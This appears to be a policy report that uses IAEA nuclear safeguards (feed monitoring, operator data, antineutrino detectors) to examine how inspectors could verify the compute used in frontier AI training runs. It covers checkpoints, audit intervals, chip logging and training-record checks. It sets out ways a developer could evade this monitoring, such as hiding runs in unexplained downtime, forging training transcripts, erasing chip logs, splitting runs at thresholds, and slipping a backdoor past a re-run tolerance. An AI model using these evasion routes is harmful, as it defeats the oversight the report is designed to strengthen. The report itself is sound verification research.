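It can also fail, as a seal can, and the failure is harder to recover from. Inspectors can make up for a broken seal on a light-water core by counting the assemblies at the next shutdown, but if the monitoring around a molten-salt core fails, they have to fall back on an inventory that may not be accurate enough to show a loss of 8 kg. Bowden (2010), a Livermore physicist, warned that lost continuity of knowledge over the core would be difficult to recover in reactors with continuous or finely divided fuel.

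The Oak Ridge approach is designed for American domestic rules, which guard against thieves. The IAEA has to assume that the state itself may be cheating with the operator's full cooperation, so it can't accept the plant's flow meter readings without checking them. Chirayath and colleagues left international safeguards out of their study.

#### Measuring the salt on its way in

Fresh salt is easier to measure than the salt in the core because it has not yet been irradiated. An accurate record of it would show whether the operator had added less fuel than declared, or had added extra uranium to make plutonium. Hogue, Swinney and colleagues (2025), in *An In Situ Feed Monitoring System for Molten Salt Reactors*, compared 19 measurement techniques and chose three to use together. Scales weigh the salt, a gamma-ray detector measures the uranium's enrichment, and K-edge densitometry measures the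 uranium concentration from how the salt absorbs X-rays of particular energies.

None of the equipment may touch the salt, which can be as hot as 750 °C. That ruled out some accurate methods, such as mass spectrometry, which can measure uranium concentration to better than 1 per cent but requires removing a sample and waiting more than 24 hours. K-edge densitometry takes minutes, and in published results it has measured concentration to within 0.25 to 5 per cent. It is mature elsewhere, but the team rated it 1 on the nine-point scale of technical readiness for molten-salt reactors.

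By August 2025 they had tried several gamma-ray detectors on a loop of salt containing depleted uranium at TerraPower, an American reactor company, and were analysing the data. They had not yet tested K-edge densitometry on uranium-bearing salt or combined the three instruments in a working loop.

The IAEA is trying to get involved earlier than it did at HTR-PM. In 2018 it began a programme to work with designers of small reactors, including molten-salt and gas-cooled ones, before anyone orders one. World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design* counted ten participating states. Each project should end in an internal technical report that the agency can use when a state declares construction. But participation is voluntary, and IAEA staff reported in Whitlock, Newton and Lee, *Safeguards by design*, that progress had been slower than they expected.

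### Using the operator's own data

Inspectors who can't count the fuel in a core might still be able to tell whether the reactor is behaving as declared. Whitlock and Trask proposed in 2011 that the IAEA should analyse a plant's operating data in near real time. At a CANDU, the data would include neutron levels around the core, pressures, temperatures, positions of the control devices and movements of the fuelling machines. The IAEA's software would reduce hundreds of signals to fewer than ten indicators, any one of which could show a significant departure from normal operation.

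Refuelling is the clearest example of how this would work. The software would use the pattern of neutrons in the core, much as the operator does, to predict which tubes the operator was likely to refuel next. It would then compare that prediction with records from the fuelling machines and discharge monitors. A person would get involved only if the two differed significantly. Whitlock and Trask wanted to develop the method at CANDUs, where the IAEA could check it against bundle counts, and later apply it to pebble-bed and molten-salt reactors.

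But the data come from the operator's instruments, in the country the IAEA is checking. A state could replay an old recording or feed in invented values. Whitlock and Trask argued that hundreds of signals from one physical process depend on each other in ways that are hard to imitate, so software could look for inconsistent values. They also suggested adding a changing electronic signature to each raw signal to show its source and time.

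Neither answer is complete. The operator knows the physics of the reactor better than anyone and could use its own simulator to generate consistent false data. A signature protects a signal after the IAEA adds it, but it can't show that the sensor was measuring the real reactor. Garrett and colleagues describe a partial remedy for equipment that an operator and the IAEA share, in which the agency takes its own encrypted copy of the signal inside a tamper-indicating enclosure. The agency has to copy the signal close to the sensor for this to be much use, and it would have to do so for every signal it relied on.

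Whitlock and Trask described a concept but reported no trial. Whitlock later joined the IAEA, and Whitlock and colleagues still listed monitoring operators' process data as only a potential measure for small reactors, provided the agency could be certain where the data came from.

### Antineutrinos: a signal nobody can block

An antineutrino detector would avoid the authentication problem, because it would belong to the IAEA and stand outside the core. The fragments of each split atom release about six antineutrinos as they decay. These particles pass through shielding almost unimpeded, and a state can't hide them or easily fake them.

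The number of antineutrinos a detector registers depends on the reactor's power and fuel. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) reports that fission of uranium-235 produces about 50 per cent more detectable antineutrinos than fission of plutonium-239. In a light-water reactor running at constant power, the count therefore falls slowly as plutonium replaces uranium. In a reactor refuelled while running, the count should stay level once the core has reached a steady mix of new and old fuel.

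Antineutrinos also pass through detectors, so catching them takes tonnes of material. The usual detector is a tank of liquid rich in hydrogen. Very occasionally, an antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus and turns it into a neutron and a positron. The positron gives a flash of light at once, and the neutron gives another within about 200 millionths of a second, when a nucleus in the liquid absorbs it. The pair of flashes distinguishes an antineutrino from most other radiation.

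American researchers ran prototype antineutrino detectors at the San Onofre power station in California between 2003 and 2008. The detectors worked unattended for months at a time and could track shutdowns, changes in power and the ageing of the fuel, but they could not detect a significant quantity of missing plutonium. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) estimated that such detectors, combined with other safeguards information, could determine a reactor's fissile content to within a few dozen kilograms.

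#### The test planned for Point Lepreau

After the San Onofre trials, an IAEA expert meeting in 2008 suggested reactors refuelled while running as a promising use for antineutrino detectors. *Development of an Antineutrino Detector to Monitor the Operation of a CANDU6* (Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues, 2011) describes a plan to try this at Point Lepreau, a CANDU station in eastern Canada, where the reactor was about to restart with a completely fresh core. The team hoped to monitor the fuel for several hundred days as it evolved to a steady state. This period interests inspectors because some of the spent fuel it produces has been only lightly irradiated.

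The detector would be 75 metres from the core rather than 25 as at San Onofre, and the extra distance alone makes the flow of antineutrinos nine times weaker. To compensate, the team built a detector with 3.6 tonnes of liquid instead of 0.64 and at least twice the efficiency, and expected roughly as many counts as at San Onofre. The San Onofre figures imply about 390 counts a day.

At that rate, the detector could not have followed individual refuellings. Random variation alone gives an uncertainty of about 5 per cent on a day's count. Replacing eight bundles changes less than 0.2 per cent of the fuel in the core, and measuring the count to that precision would take about 640 days, even with no background. The detector could have checked the reactor's power and its long-term fuel mix, but the IAEA would still have needed its bundle counters.

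Background signals are a particular problem at these reactors. Cosmic rays can produce pairs of flashes that look just like those from antineutrinos, and researchers can measure how many only when the reactor is off. Refuelling while running makes the detector attractive, but it also makes the detector harder to calibrate because shutdowns are fewer and shorter.

Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues (2012) reported in *Online Monitoring of a CANDU6 On-Load Refueled Reactor* that the detector was complete and had passed its tests by June 2012. They planned to install it later that year, so their results come from tests before installation and include no measurements from Point Lepreau.

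After Darlington's Unit 2 restarted in 2020, Canadian researchers monitored its fresh CANDU core for nine months, using neutron detectors outside the containment building instead of antineutrino detectors (van der Ende, Cellucci and colleagues, 2021, *Neutron Detection Monitoring Outside Of Containment Of A Power Reactor*). Earlier neutron measurements at a power reactor had shown signs of spent fuel moving during refuelling, which an antineutrino detector would miss, but shielding can weaken a neutron signal.

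#### Where antineutrinos might help

Unlike seals and cameras, an antineutrino detector can help an inspector who arrives after the fuel has moved, because it measures the core as it is now. This advantage is relevant to the failures at Yongbyon. In *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013) calculated what detectors could have found in North Korea with the access that the IAEA actually had, and concluded that two independent methods would have shown with very high confidence whether the operator had replaced the core in 1989.

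They also found that detectors just outside the building could meet the IAEA's goals for quantity and timeliness at many reactors producing 0.1 to 1 gigawatt of heat. Point Lepreau, at 2.2 gigawatts, is too large. Each HTR-PM reactor and some molten-salt designs are within the range, but the method might still not work on their fuel.

People who might use the detectors have been less enthusiastic than the physicists. For *Nu Tools* (2021), Akindele, Bowden and colleagues interviewed 41 experts, including safeguards practitioners and reactor operators, and found that the safeguards community was satisfied with its existing tools at the vast majority of reactors. It saw no specific role for neutrinos there. Advanced reactors were a possible exception, as were future agreements in which a state lets others monitor a reactor without letting them inside.

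Development has since concentrated on detectors that are easier to move and install. *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator* (2025) describes ROADSTR, a mobile prototype built by an American project that uses solid plastic instead of liquid. In Brazil, the Neutrinos-Angra experiment has a detector in a shipping container 25 metres from a power reactor. The *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026) reports that it has detected the difference between the reactor being on and off. These are still research projects, and the IAEA does not use antineutrino detectors in routine safeguards.

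## What stops, and what is saved, during a frontier training run

A large training run stops far more often than a power reactor does, usually because hardware has failed. Most stops last minutes and come without warning, so inspectors could not plan visits around them as the IAEA does around refuelling shutdowns. But a model in training, unlike a reactor core, can be copied. Engineers regularly save a complete copy, which inspectors could examine while the run continued, so they would not need to wait for a stop.

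The published papers on these runs mostly explain how to keep expensive chips busy. They establish what stops and what is saved, but this report infers from them what an inspector could do with the saved files.

### Steps and stages

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions, pool their results, and only then update the weights. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds on average. The weights stay the same for most of that time, although every chip is busy, so an engineer who copies the weights between two updates gets a consistent copy of the whole model.

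*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) divides training into three stages. Pretraining on a vast amount of web text produces a base model with broad knowledge. Midtraining uses better-quality text and examples of step-by-step reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

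Beam, which the American company Reflection released in November 2026, is the best-documented recent case. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, and two phases of midtraining took about four days. The main reinforcement learning run then lasted four weeks on about 10,500 chips. Engineers change the data, the settings, and sometimes the number of chips between stages, so each boundary is a planned break.

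The stages branched after pretraining. Reflection used the same pretrained checkpoint to train a second model that specialised in safety, then trained the final model to combine what the two had learned. An inspector who followed only one chain of checkpoints would have missed the other.

### How often training stops

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a detailed count of stops from an earlier generation. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to about 16,000 chips, and the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or for changes to the settings or data. About 78 per cent of the other 419 came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips worked in lockstep, so a single failure could force the whole job to restart from its last checkpoint. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the time went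 into useful training, and the job needed significant manual intervention only three times.

Restarting everything after a failure wastes a lot of time on larger clusters. With 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart took up to ten of those minutes, which left 44 per cent of the time for training. They instead split the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with a complete copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its group goes offline. Once repaired, the group fetches the current weights from the memory of a healthy group and rejoins. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three, which would raise productive time to 80 per cent.

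Google had already done something similar for Gemini 2.5, which it trained across several data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but each interruption lasted only tens of seconds, and the run continued at about 97 per cent of its normal rate while the failed part recovered. The chips were computing 93.4 per cent of the time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a similar measure of 97 per cent for Gemini 1.0, a smaller run.

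Beam's pretraining was disrupted more, although it used fewer chips. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median wait for the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and the job typically took another 50 minutes to return to 95 per cent of full speed. Several power failures shut down Reflection's entire fleet. Only 77 per cent of the 21.9 days went into steps that counted towards the final model, although the share rose to 92 per cent after a planned relaunch for the last fifth of the steps.

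Training is therefore not strictly continuous. A run that lasts weeks may stop several times a day, or part of it may stop while the rest continues. A partial stop is closer to online refuelling than to the cycle of a light-water reactor. But whether a run stops fully or partly matters less to an inspector than the same distinction does at a reactor, because opening a light-water core gives access to fuel that was previously out of reach, while the checkpoint left by a stopped run was already in storage.

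### Reinforcement learning and models that keep changing

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop all at once and harder to separate from ordinary use of a model. About 80 per cent of the resources in Beam's main run went to inference, on chips that generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The rest included the trainer, which updated the weights while new attempts were still coming in. Reflection could usually repair a failed inference server without restarting the trainer. Only trainer failures, about 16 per cent of the total, or coordination failures forced the whole job to restart.

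This run used about 294,000 chip-days (chips multiplied by days), more than twice the roughly 135,000 used for Beam's pretraining. Chip-days don't convert directly to FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per second in some tasks than in others, but Lambert also judges that reinforcement learning now generally uses more compute than pretraining, much of it for inference. A chip that generates practice attempts does much the same work as a chip that answers customers, so an inspector who ignored every chip doing inference would have missed most of Beam's reinforcement learning.

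Some companies continue training after release. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on signals from users and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. That rate would yield about 1,750 checkpoints a year, none of them final. This is the closest parallel to refuelling at a CANDU, because there is no natural point at which to take stock. An inspector would have to keep a running total of compute, because many small updates could add up to a large amount, much as a protracted diversion adds up to a significant quantity.

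The running total may not start at zero either. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open checkpoint from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's chips did only part of the computation that produced the model, and records from those chips would not cover Moonshot's part.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint at Meta contains the weights, the state of the optimiser and the position in the training data. The optimiser is the procedure that uses each batch's results to change the weights. The most common kind keeps two running averages for every weight, so its state can take up more space than the weights. For reinforcement learning, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends saving the step count, the state of the random-number generators, the schedule for the size of updates and a pointer into the store of past attempts.

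A full checkpoint from Beam's pretraining took up 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes for each of the model's 501 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone would take up 1 terabyte.

Reflection's engineers could save all this with almost no effect on training. When a save is due, the chips copy their state into the host computers' memory while they run the next step's calculations. The system delays the next weight update until it has copied the old weights. A separate program then writes the copy to storage, and can finish even if training crashes. The inspector's copy could come from storage, so the chips would not have to wait for it. Transferring 7.7 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 1.7 hours.

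What the inspector gets is an inventory of one training run on one date, with the size of the model, the number of steps so far and how far the run has gone through the data. That is enough for a rough estimate of compute. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight that the token uses (a token is a word or part of a word). Beam uses 23.4 billion of its weights for any one token, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

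6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips provide a second estimate. Each had a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and averaged 18 per cent of that over the steps it executed, and 77 per cent of the 21.9 days counted towards the final model:

6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 18% × 21.9 days × 77% ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The two agree to within about 10%. Comparing them is like comparing the discharge monitor with the bundle counter at a CANDU reactor, except that the company being checked supplied every number. Anyone who can write to the file that stores the step count can change it, so to rely on the count, an inspector would also have to check the saved weights against logs from the chips.

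### What the copies leave out

A training run's checkpoints contain no information about other jobs on the same chips. Reflection used its cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days during Beam's pretraining. At the run's average speed, the cluster could have performed about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, roughly a tenth of the compute used to pretrain Beam. Reflection disclosed this, but the checkpoints would have been the same if it had not.

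In all, about five of the 21.9 days did not count towards the final model. An inspector with only the checkpoints could not tell five days of breakdowns from two days of breakdowns and three of secret training. Chips also do work that is later thrown away. For Gemini 2.5, about 4.5 per cent of the steps computed were replays or rollbacks while engineers investigated problems. Even an honest company's figures would therefore not balance exactly, and a dishonest company could hide something in the gap, as an operator could at a bulk-handling plant.

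The steps between two saves matter less for the compute total. Salpekar and colleagues save a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. In that time, 100,000 chips each doing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would complete 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of 10^25.

They matter more to an inspector who wants to know what the model learned from. A checkpoint records a position in the training data but doesn't contain the data, and nobody can recover the list of documents from the weights. Meta's system records the data position at every step, and its rules require the run to use each batch exactly once. This record is finer than the checkpoints, but the company could still have changed the data that the positions refer to.

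An inspector could test the record by starting from one checkpoint, rerunning the declared steps on the declared data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. This works best if the same inputs always produce exactly the same outputs. Google can already replay individual steps this way, and did so for about 0.25 per cent of Gemini 2.5's steps to find chips that were silently making errors. Roughly 6 per cent of those replays exposed a hardware fault. Meta has a repeatable mode for diagnosing faulty machines, but using it means turning off some of the optimisations that make training fast. The inspector would also need the software that was used between the two checkpoints. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes months-long pretraining runs during which engineers keep changing the code, so the inspector might need a different version for each interval.

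#### Saves that disappear

Engineers save checkpoints to recover from failures, and old checkpoints soon stop being useful for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping the last three and deleting the rest automatically. Some saves never reach a disk. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, propose keeping small, frequent saves in the machines' memory and sending only the large base checkpoints to permanent storage. During Beam's reinforcement learning, new weights passed directly from the trainer's memory to the inference servers.

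An inspector who arrived in the fourth week of a run might therefore find no checkpoints from the first week, even if the company had hidden nothing. Requiring companies to keep some of the files would fix this, and the amount of storage needed looks manageable. Checkpoints the size of Beam's, saved every 33 minutes, would total about 330 terabytes a day and 7.3 petabytes over 21.9 days. Meta had 240 petabytes of storage for Llama 3's pretraining in 2024.

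### How soon a run crosses a threshold

Some existing rules attach duties to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The time a run needs to get there is:

**Time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training calculations achieve. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each would together do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and 10^26 in about 29 days.

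Sites that fast now exist. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, as the largest by computing power in late 2026. It puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts each H100 as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, its peak when it works with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch believes most frontier runs use. At 40 per cent utilisation:

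1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 40% ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP per second

That may be optimistic. Llama 3 achieved 38 to 43 per cent, but that was of the chip's peak with 16-bit numbers, which is half as high. The table therefore also includes Colossus 2 at 20 per cent, close to the speed per H100 that Meta achieved in 2024.

| Hardware | FLOP per second achieved | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
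| Llama 3's 16,384 chips | 6.6 × 10^18 | 18 days | 177 days |
| 100,000 chips (example above) | 4 × 10^19 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| A site ten times as fast | 4 × 10^20 | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days |
| Colossus 2 at 20% utilisation | 5.8 × 10^20 | 4.8 hours | 2 days |
| Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.4 hours | 24 hours |

These times assume that the run uses every chip and never stops. Nobody has shown that a single run has used all of Colossus 2's chips. Epoch AI lists three companies as users of the site and notes in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that operators can divide a data centre among many jobs. A developer who hid a run in a tenth of Colossus 2 would need about 24 hours to reach 10^25 and ten days to reach 10^26, even at the faster rate.

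#### The longest gap between audits

Suppose auditors examine a site at regular intervals, and a developer starts an undeclared run just after they leave. They will catch it before the threshold only if the next audit takes place, and produces a result, before the run gets there:

**Longest interval = time to threshold − time needed to complete the audit**

If an audit gave its result instantly, audits in the 100,000-chip example would have to be less than 2.9 days apart to catch a run before 10^25, and less than 29 days apart to catch it before 10^26. At Colossus 2, using the faster rate, the limits would be 2.4 hours and 24 hours. If auditors needed six hours to copy and analyse the files, they could visit Colossus 2 every 18 hours and still catch a run before 10^26, but no schedule of visits would catch one before 10^25. Transferring a checkpoint the size of Beam's would alone take 1.7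 of the 2.4 hours.

Auditors would have to plan for the fastest plausible run, which could be faster than the table shows. Epoch expects its estimates of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. If Colossus 2 could compute 1.4 times as fast as Epoch estimates, a run would reach 10^26 in 17 hours. A developer could also spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

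Starting from an existing checkpoint would save even more time. If a developer already had a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would need only 10^25 more to reach the higher threshold, which Colossus 2 could supply in 2.4 hours. Auditors would therefore need to know the site's speed and how much compute had gone into every checkpoint the developer held, including any from other companies.

The permissible interval is also shrinking. Colossus 1 became the largest site in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would have needed about 15 days to reach 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, and each doubling halves the interval.

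The IAEA's three-month goal for spent fuel allows for the time a state would need to process the fuel. A trained model requires no such processing, so its developer can use it as soon as the last training step is complete. Auditors who only need to establish afterwards that a run crossed a threshold can visit much less often, provided that the checkpoints and logs survive until they arrive. To stop a run at Colossus 2 before it crosses the threshold, they would need to check at least daily for 10^26 and every couple of hours for 10^25. Instruments that record and report automatically should do these checks.

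## Chip logs with occasional inspection

Auditors who visit a data centre only occasionally cannot rely on checkpoints alone, because a developer is unlikely to hand over any from a secret run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a record of the training run behind each fingerprint they found. The chips would keep recording between visits, as the counters at a CANDU reactor do.

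Shavit assumed an opponent, possibly a state, that breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply. In the worked examples, inspectors detect a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. Detection by then can establish a violation but usually can't stop it, because Colossus 2 could take a model past 10^26 FLOP within about two days.

### What the chip records

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so engineers split its weights into shards and spread them across many chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) would pause the chip, copy its shard to storage that the developer controls, and compute a hash, which is a short code calculated from the shard. The same shard always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data that matches it. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that only it can write to, or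 sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust.

The logging times have to be random because a developer who knew them could load an innocuous model just beforehand. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it stops the developer from substituting another file when inspectors ask for the shard, because only the original will match.

When a chip pauses to take a snapshot, it may hold up every other chip in the run. Shavit's examples assume that each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, so a run with 100,000 chips would have one every 8.6 seconds. If each snapshot stopped the whole run for a second, the developer would lose about 12 per cent of its computing time. Taking one per chip every 100 days would cut the loss to about 1 per cent, but inspectors would then have to examine more chips. Copying in the background, as Reflection does with its checkpoints,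 might avoid most of the loss.

A harder problem is that the same chips also run climate models and other software that has no weights to log. Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell such software from training and would exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### What an inspector does

The inspector goes to the data centre, or the developer ships the server to a neutral site after taking out its storage. The inspector then:

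1. compares the chip's serial number with a register of who owns which chips, in case the developer has sold the chip or is presenting a different one;
2. reads the hashes in the log, so that the developer can be asked to explain each one;
3. looks for physical signs that someone has interfered with the logging.

The register would start at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient training. Inspectors would count the chips at these plants and trace each one to its owner, who would have to report any resale or loss.

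### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 1 per cent of a developer's chips were used in an undeclared run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was.

The number they need depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on how many the developer owns.

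| Share of chips in the undeclared run | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A chip that took part might not have logged anything, so Shavit's formula includes the chance that it did. If *q* is the share of chips used, *f* the average number of snapshots per chip per day, *t* the length of the run in days and *s* the number of chips inspected, then for one round of inspections:

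**Chance of detection = 1 − [1 − q(1 − e^(−ft))]^s**

Inspecting 300 chips gives a 94 per cent chance of detecting a 30-day run on 1 per cent of the chips if snapshots are ten days apart. If they are 100 days apart, inspectors would need to check about 1,150 chips to reach 95 per cent.

Shavit proved that finishing a training run before most of its chips have logged anything does not help a developer avoid detection, because a faster run needs more chips. For example, the same amount of computation could take one day on 30 per cent of the chips. Only about a tenth of those would have logged a snapshot, but a sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Using fewer chips for longer reduced the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent in Shavit's calculations, because inspectors return every month and get more chances to find a snapshot.

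A snapshot that the chip took before the run crossed the threshold does not prove a violation, because the developer can say that training stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the threshold. A regulator could compensate by looking for runs half as large.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP with 90 per cent probability would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one person could inspect 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But Shavit assumed a world stock equivalent to only 30 million H100s, and Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million. For a fixed threshold, the number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's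 computing power.

These figures assume that every chip is on the register and that its log survives until someone inspects it. If half of the 1 per cent were unregistered, the chance of finding one of the other half in a sample of 300 would fall from 95 to about 78 per cent. If all of them were unregistered, the chance would be zero, however large the sample. The IAEA has the same difficulty with Iran's centrifuges, which it can count only if Iran shows them.

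A missing log is less damaging if the inspectors notice. Shavit would treat signs of tampering as evidence against the developer, and would investigate a claim that many chips had been lost or destroyed. But if a developer could erase a log without leaving a trace, a chip used in a violation would pass inspection, and the sampling calculations would be wrong without anyone knowing.

### Does the training record match the weights?

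Once inspectors have a hash, the developer must produce the matching shard and a training transcript. The transcript consists of the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints saved during training. Inspectors then have to confirm that the developer really trained the model this way and did not invent the transcript to fit the shard.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed repeating only selected segments between checkpoints, to settle disputes over who owns a model. They assumed that a cheat would have less computing power than the original trainer. A state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the run.

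In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud called the problem proof-of-training-data and combined several tests. One test requires the developer to calculate a number from the entire dataset before training, and to use it to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would give a completely different order, so a dishonest developer can't choose data afterwards that would lead to weights it already has.

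Another test relies on memorisation. For a while after training on a piece of text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Inspectors can measure this using the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts badly:

**Memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the declared text**

The result should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text. If the developer made up the checkpoint, there will be no jump.

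Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and then forged the record in four ways.

| Forgery | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs | The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later model had not memorised the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints showed no memorisation of the declared data |
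| Leaving out some of the declared data | Memorisation was lower than it should have been, even with only 5% left out |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | The memorisation test found nothing, but repeating the segment exposed it |

Undeclared data matters most for a limit on compute, because extra data means extra training, and it also takes the most compute to detect. In the GPT-2 test, adding it to a single segment made the weights change by an unusual amount, which inspectors could use to decide where to look. If the developer spread it more widely, inspectors could choose segments at random and calculate how many to repeat in the same way as for chips. With undeclared data in 10 per cent of the segments, repeating 29 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding some. Beam's pretraining, with a checkpoint every 33 minutes, would have had about 960 segments, so repeating 29 would take about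 3 per cent of the original compute. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would probably go undetected.

The other tests use less compute. Checking 1 per cent of the data in each segment added 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run, not counting any re-running.

The method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data and nobody can fix its order in advance. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023, because reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a run like Beam's.

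### Why a re-run may not match

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. It computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds down to 100 after each addition, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. An AI chip adds many numbers in an order that may vary, and the small differences build up over thousands of steps. As *Hawkeye* (2026) points out, a correct computation may therefore not match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that it "proves nothing" if the hash of a re-run differs from the original.

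Shavit's scheme avoids part of this problem. The hash in the chip only has to match the shard that the developer kept, and an honest developer's copy will match exactly. Inspectors then compare their re-run with that copy and allow a small difference. A strict tolerance leads to false accusations, while a loose one leaves room for small changes to the weights, such as a hidden backdoor.

Newer systems also allow a tolerance when comparing results. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a customer must commit to its checkpoints before it learns which segments of the training a committee will repeat. The customer pays only if all the repeated segments pass. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A protected part of a processor repeats the computation for selected layers and steps and compares the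 results with those recorded.

Another solution is to make the chips add everything in a fixed order. Gensyn, a company that builds tools for distributed training, did this for a model it released with its training data, all its checkpoints and the software for auditing them. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), anyone can repeat any step of the run on a single ordinary machine, even one with different hardware, and get exactly the same bits. That removes the objection for developers who are willing to train this way. Others would have to change their software and would probably lose some speed, as Meta does when it uses its repeatable mode.

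### Chips that do their own checking

Shavit's chips only keep records, which people examine later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that checks the work as it happens. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. It could sign a statement that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact number. It could also block a run that broke a rule.

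If each chip keeps a single running total of FLOP, work can be counted twice when chips exchange results. For example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reach 5,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data, and send the list of counts with any data it passes on. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes.

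A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping a run just short of it, saving a checkpoint and loading that into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or holding the data for a period before anyone can use it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP this way would take at least 30 months.

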